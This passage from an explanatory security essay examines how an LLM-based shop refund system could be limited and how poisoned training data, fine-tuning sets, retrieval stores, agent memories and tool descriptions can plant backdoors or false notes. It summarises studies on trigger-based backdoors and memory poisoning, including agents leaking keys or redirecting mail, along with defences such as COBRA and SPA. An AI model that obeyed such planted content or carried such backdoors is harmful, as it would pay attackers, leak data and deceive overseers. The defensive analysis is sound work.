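| Account on file and a €500 daily cap | €500 | Customers |
| Both, with staff approval of every refund | €500 if staff approve without checking | Customers |

Paying refunds only to the account on file removes most of the reason to attack, although it does not reduce the largest possible loss. To stop a thief who changes that account, the shop should delay refunds after a change or confirm the change with the customer in another way.

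The daily cap needs only a short rule in the payment code. If *S* is the total that the program has already paid out that day and *a* is the new refund, the code pays only if

*S* + *a* ≤ 500

and otherwise passes the message to staff. The code has to check and update the total in one step, or two payments at the same moment could both fit under the cap. The rule has to cover all customers together, because an attacker with many accounts could get around a separate cap for each one.

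A daily cap of €500 still allows a loss of €15,000 over 30 days if nobody notices, so the system should alert someone when the cap is reached. The cap also lets an attacker delay honest customers, because ten false claims of €50 each in the morning would use it up and later refunds would have to wait for a member of staff. A shop that normally pays more than €500 a day in small refunds would need a higher cap and have to accept a larger possible loss.

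The shop could also limit refunds in its database. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes that databases enforce rules about how records may change, whatever program makes the request. One such rule could allow an order to go from "delivered" to "refunded" only once. If another rule limited the refund to the price of the order, a customer could never get back more than they had paid, however many messages they sent.

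Of the three remedies, only staff approval could catch a lie about a vase, and staff would need information that the classifier wasn't given. Someone who sees just the customer's message and an "approve" button has no better evidence than the model had. They could judge the claim better if they also saw the order, a photograph of the damage and the customer's earlier refunds.

The figures from Hossain and colleagues give a rough idea of what careless approval could cost. If staff approved false claims as often as the volunteers approved unsafe requests on the simplest screen, 55 of the 100 claims would succeed. Without a cap, the shop would lose €2,750, or about €1,200 at the rate for the best screen. The cap would limit the loss to €500 in either case, so the shop should keep it even if every refund needs staff approval.

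Staff time is limited, and checking every €5 refund would probably make them less careful with the larger ones. The shop could let the program pay small refunds to established customers, but have staff check repeated claims and any from new customers or recently changed accounts.

None of these remedies helps a customer whose complaint the classifier has marked as spam, because no money moves and nobody receives a request for approval. The message is still in the archive, so staff could find some of these mistakes by reading a random sample of archived messages each day.

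## What changes when stored or training data is poisoned?

An attacker who poisons stored or training data has to do it only once, and the poisoned data can keep changing answers for months, including answers about other people's messages. A hostile message affects only the model call that processes it, so the attacker has to send another message to get another false answer.

An attacker can plant material in a model's training data, the documents an agent searches, the agent's memory, or its tool descriptions.

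| Where the attacker plants text | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts | Which calls it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | Sending a message | One call | The call that reads it |
| Training data | Publishing text that a developer collects, or supplying training examples | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Any call whose input contains the attacker's trigger |
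| Searchable store | Adding a document | Until someone removes it | Calls for which the search returns it |
| Agent's memory | Sending something that the agent reads and takes notes on | Until someone deletes or corrects the note | Later calls that recall the note |
| Tool description | Running or taking over a tool that the agent uses | Until someone removes the tool | Every call that shows the model its list of tools |

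### Training data

Developers train large models mostly on text from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. A poisoner usually wants to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears in its input. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so they are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the larger ones received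 proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to try to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents.

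Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and it would do the shop little harm beyond some failed messages. Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor right after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

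The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model using a smaller set of examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A developer therefore can't rely on adding clean data to prevent the attack.

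In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining can make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained three models with up to 4 billion parameters on web text containing 0.1% poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a computer.

The backdoor remained after the training on clean data. The more effective trigger was a folder path containing a particular company's name, which a victim might use anyway. With this trigger, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. A rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, worked for only 10.5% of requests on the largest model. Without a trigger,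 the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for an attacker who can wait, but it is a poor measure of how often a single attempt works. A success rate of only about 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% figure.

The attack also needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. By the paper's figures, 0.1% of the training text was roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked for 1.4% of requests. The finding about 250 documents therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages could take over an agent. But Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison, and commercial models are much larger than any they tested. Poisoning 0.1% may also be achievable, since Souly and colleagues cite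 an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of one widely used training collection.

### Classifiers trained on customers' messages

An attacker needs to poison less data if the classifier's owner fine-tunes it. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. For each trigger, a two-word name, they added 150 mislabeled examples, or 3% of the training data.

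When a new text contained a trigger, the models assigned it the attacker's category 88% to 99% of the time, compared with about 20% when it contained a name that was not a trigger. Three triggers worked in the same model without weakening one another. The researchers could remove the backdoors by retraining selected parts of the model, but they chose those parts by comparing the poisoned model with a clean one. A shop that doesn't suspect poisoning would have no reason to make that comparison.

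This attack requires control over the categories as well as the text. The shop's customers write the messages, but if staff assign the categories for training, a customer can't easily add a wrong one. It becomes easier if the shop trains each new classifier on the old one's decisions, because every false claim that received a refund would become an example of a message that deserves one.

### Stores that an agent searches

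Many programs search a collection of documents before a model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search typically compares the meaning of the question with that of each stored passage and gives the model the closest few. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a poisoned document can keep affecting answers across many questions or sessions. But it affects an answer only if the search returns it.

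Many experiments skip the retrieval step and give the attacker's text directly to the model. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) included retrieval, using 11 standard document collections. The search never returned ordinary planted instructions for natural questions, but it returned text adapted to a particular question almost every time, even from collections with millions of documents.

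The study's attacker could add only one item to the collection and could not see the rest, but had to predict the question and have access to the model that the search used to compare meanings. In one full test, a user asked about a common topic in their email, and a single poisoned message led agents built on GPT-4o to send out secret login keys in about 80% of trials. GPT-4o is an old model, so current agents might obey such a message much less often, but the finding about the search doesn't depend on how well the agent resists instructions.

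*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why older attacks often look stronger in papers than in practice. Real systems split long documents into pieces, which can cut the planted text in two, and users rarely word a question exactly as the attacker expected. Slight rewording could halve an attack's success. The paper's own attack allows for both problems, and was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier ones at making a system state false facts and up to 6 times as effective at biasing its opinions. If an older attack fails in a developer's test, that is therefore little evidence that the store is safe.

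The shop might use such a store to improve its classifier, for example by showing the model the five most similar old messages and their categories. This could help with unusual requests, but it would also put one customer's text into the prompt used to classify another customer's message. If the model reads each document in a separate call, an attacker can influence only one value per document. A shared store removes that limit because one planted message can influence many later answers.

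### An agent's memory

Some agents write notes about their users and work, and reread them in later sessions. If an agent also takes notes on messages from strangers, an attacker can poison this memory by sending a message, without having direct access to the memory.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attacker who could only send emails and calendar invitations. In one example, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. The address is another false argument, but the attacker supplied it days earlier, in a message the user may never have opened.

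After letting each agent build up a memory from a simulated working week, the researchers tried 16 attacks on five memory systems, each with four models. The agents saved about 98% of the planted notes and later acted on about 60%. A defence that checked each note before saving it and again before using it greatly reduced the attacks' success.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger models against an attacker who controls a document the user shares with an assistant. The table covers notes meant to cause a harmful action later. The second column gives the share of attempts in which the assistant saved the note, and the third gives how often an agent acted on such a note when the note was in its context and the user's request was on a related subject.

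| Model | Saved the false note | Acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude rarely saved the notes but often followed them once they were in memory. Models seem to treat their own notes as reliable, so the best time to stop the attack is probably before the agent saves the notes.

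The rates are lower for the complete attack, in which the agent saves the note, recalls it and acts on it. Depending on the model, this happened in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request was related to the note, and in at most 5% when it was not. The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 planted the note on each site. They had chosen attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so this shows that real products are vulnerable but not how often an attack would succeed.

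Warnings in the prompt helped some models more than others. With GPT-5.5, an optimised warning cut the assistant's rate of saving false preferences from 99.8% to 1.2%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised the rate to 15.2%. With Kimi K2.6, the adapted attack still succeeded 64.6% of the time.

Correct records already in an agent's memory may provide some protection against poisoning. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an agent whose memory is shared by hospital staff. An ordinary user tried to make it return one patient's data when someone asked about another. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate records in memory, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

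That test used only one pair of patients, and the agents in the study by Torres and colleagues also had many legitimate memories. The difference may lie in what the attacker claimed. A false record about a patient competes with correct ones, but a message about a new address looks like an update, which a useful assistant has to accept.

*MemPoison* (2026) found that ten undefended agents followed poisoned memories in 55% to 67% of cases. Memories based on tool results or messages from other agents did more harm than those based on what the user typed. An agent that records the source of each memory could therefore trust the riskier ones less.

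### Descriptions of tools

A model learns what its tools do from short descriptions, which it usually receives before it reads any message or web page. An outside company that provides a tool normally writes the description too. Zingrillo and colleagues distinguish several attacks that a provider can carry out. It can put instructions to the model in a description, register a tool under the name of one the user has already approved, or change a tool after the user has approved it.

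Attacks that place text in the list of tools reach the planner directly, because it must read what each tool does to choose one. Hiding emails and web pages from the planner does not stop these attacks.

COBRA, the defence by Zingrillo and colleagues, ties each approval to the exact text of the tool's description. When the user approves a tool, the program computes a SHA-256 hash of the description, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the text changes. If the fingerprint no longer matches, the program stops using the description and asks the user again. It also checks that each call goes to the approved server, which stops another tool from using the same name. On MCPTox, a benchmark that includes poisoned tool descriptions, an agent with COBRA completed 79% of its tasks while under attack.

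A matching fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the tool's description since the user approved it. The description may have been malicious from the start, and few users would read it closely enough to notice. A provider can leave the description alone and change what the tool does. Frequent updates by honest providers could also wear users down until they approve changes without checking them.

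Girrens and Wang's system SPA has an optional mode that hides the tool descriptions from the planner. A model first invents the tools that a request seems to need, the planner uses those, and the program then looks for real tools that match. No attack succeeded in this mode, but about three quarters of the runs failed because the program found no match. The shop's developer avoids the problem more simply by writing all four tools and their descriptions.

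### Which guarantees survive

The designs that separate reading from acting assume that an attacker can make the quarantined model return any permitted answer. Poisoning that model gives the attacker no more control than that, so the guarantee still holds. A backdoor in the shop's classifier can't add an action to the program, raise the €50 limit or get around the daily cap.

Poisoning could move losses much closer to the worst case. A trigger that works 95% of the time is more useful to an attacker than an injection that works 4% of the time, and it can appear in messages the attacker didn't write. For example, a poisoned classifier could label every complaint about a certain product as spam. If a model would rate each of 100 reviews 3 and an attacker controls only five of them, reading each review separately limits the average to 3.1. But a poisoned model reads all 100 reviews, so if they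 all contain the trigger, the average could be anything from 1 to 5.

In version B of the shop, where the extractor reads the account number from the message, a poisoned extractor could replace an honest customer's number with the attacker's. An attacker who only sends messages can't do that. Version A would still pay the right customer.

The guarantee fails if the poison reaches a part of the program that the design trusts. In Fides, Costa and colleagues trust the models, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's messages, and assume the attacker can change only the data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. Zingrillo and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how COBRA works but cannot change the plan or the protected state of the software that runs it. They also say that COBRA's protection of values depends on the plan and its limits matching what the user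 authorised.

A poisoned planner breaks these assumptions. In COBRA, the planner also sets the limits on each branch, so it could include a harmful payment and a limit that permits it. In Fides, a planner that has read nothing untrusted counts as trusted, so the code would accept its decision to make the payment. Some of Fides's protection would probably remain, because ordinary code attaches the labels. A poisoned planner could not relabel a private file as public, so a rule about who may read the file should still stop it from emailing the file to a stranger.

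Separation can still help by keeping the trigger away from the planner. If the trigger is a rare string in an email, a planner that never sees the email will not react to it. This doesn't work if the trigger is an ordinary phrase in the user's own request. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with command-line agents, the ordinary trigger was also far more effective.

Developers often use one model as both the planner and the quarantined model, or two models built on the same base. A backdoor in the shared model or base could affect both roles, and giving them different prompts would not remove it. Using models from different companies would reduce the chance that both have the same backdoor, but the planner would still have to be trustworthy. In the shop's original program, the developer wrote the branches, so no model acts as planner. A poisoned model in that program could therefore do no more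 than a hostile message that fully controls the classifier and extractor.

The shop also trusts its own rules and records. The table shows what would remain if an attacker managed to change one of them.

| What the attacker changes | Possible result in version A | What still limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier or extractor | False refunds, lost complaints | Account on file, €50 limit, daily cap |
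| Account on file | Refunds go to the attacker | €50 limit, daily cap |
| Refund rules | Larger or unlimited refunds | Only limits kept elsewhere, such as at the bank |

A false account number on file is especially hard to detect because a program with trust labels would mark it as trusted. An attacker could plant one without a break-in if an agent updates records itself after reading customers' emails about new accounts. The label would then reflect where the number is stored, even though a stranger supplied it.

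### Keeping the label on stored data

SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, prevents this by keeping trust labels on data between requests. In the two-day version of their invoice example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch the invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains the attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. If the planner reads the saved invoice, the instruction could change the plan.

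For each request, SPA's planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. When a request succeeds, the program saves each result's value, its trust label, and a description of what the value represents. The planner wrote the description without seeing the value, so it contains none of the stranger's words. On Tuesday, the planner sees only the description. If the plan uses the invoice, the program fetches the value with Monday's label, so the account number is still marked untrusted. A check before the plan runs can then reject the payment.

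To test this, Girrens and Wang turned the 97 tasks in AgentDojo into conversations of two to five requests. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees saved values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees only notes, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees only notes, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

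Attacks almost always failed, even when the planner could read the saved values, so the test provides little evidence on whether hiding them prevents delayed attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge this, explaining that AgentDojo's attacks target an agent's immediate behaviour and only weakly test stored data. The better argument for SPA is its design, since the planner can't follow instructions in text it never receives.

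The results are more informative about usefulness. Hiding the values reduced it by only 3.4 percentage points, and the agent still found and reused earlier results about 95% of the time when they were available. The label checks lowered it by another 27 points because they rejected many plans that used outside data for ordinary purposes. SPA sets one minimum level of trust for everything a tool receives, so it would block genuine invoices too, as a strict policy in Fides would.

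Girrens and Wang suggest separate rules for each argument and a way to raise a value's trust level after an explicit check. In the shop, the customer's confirmation of a new account number could be that check. Until then, the number would stay untrusted, no matter how long it had been in the shop's records.
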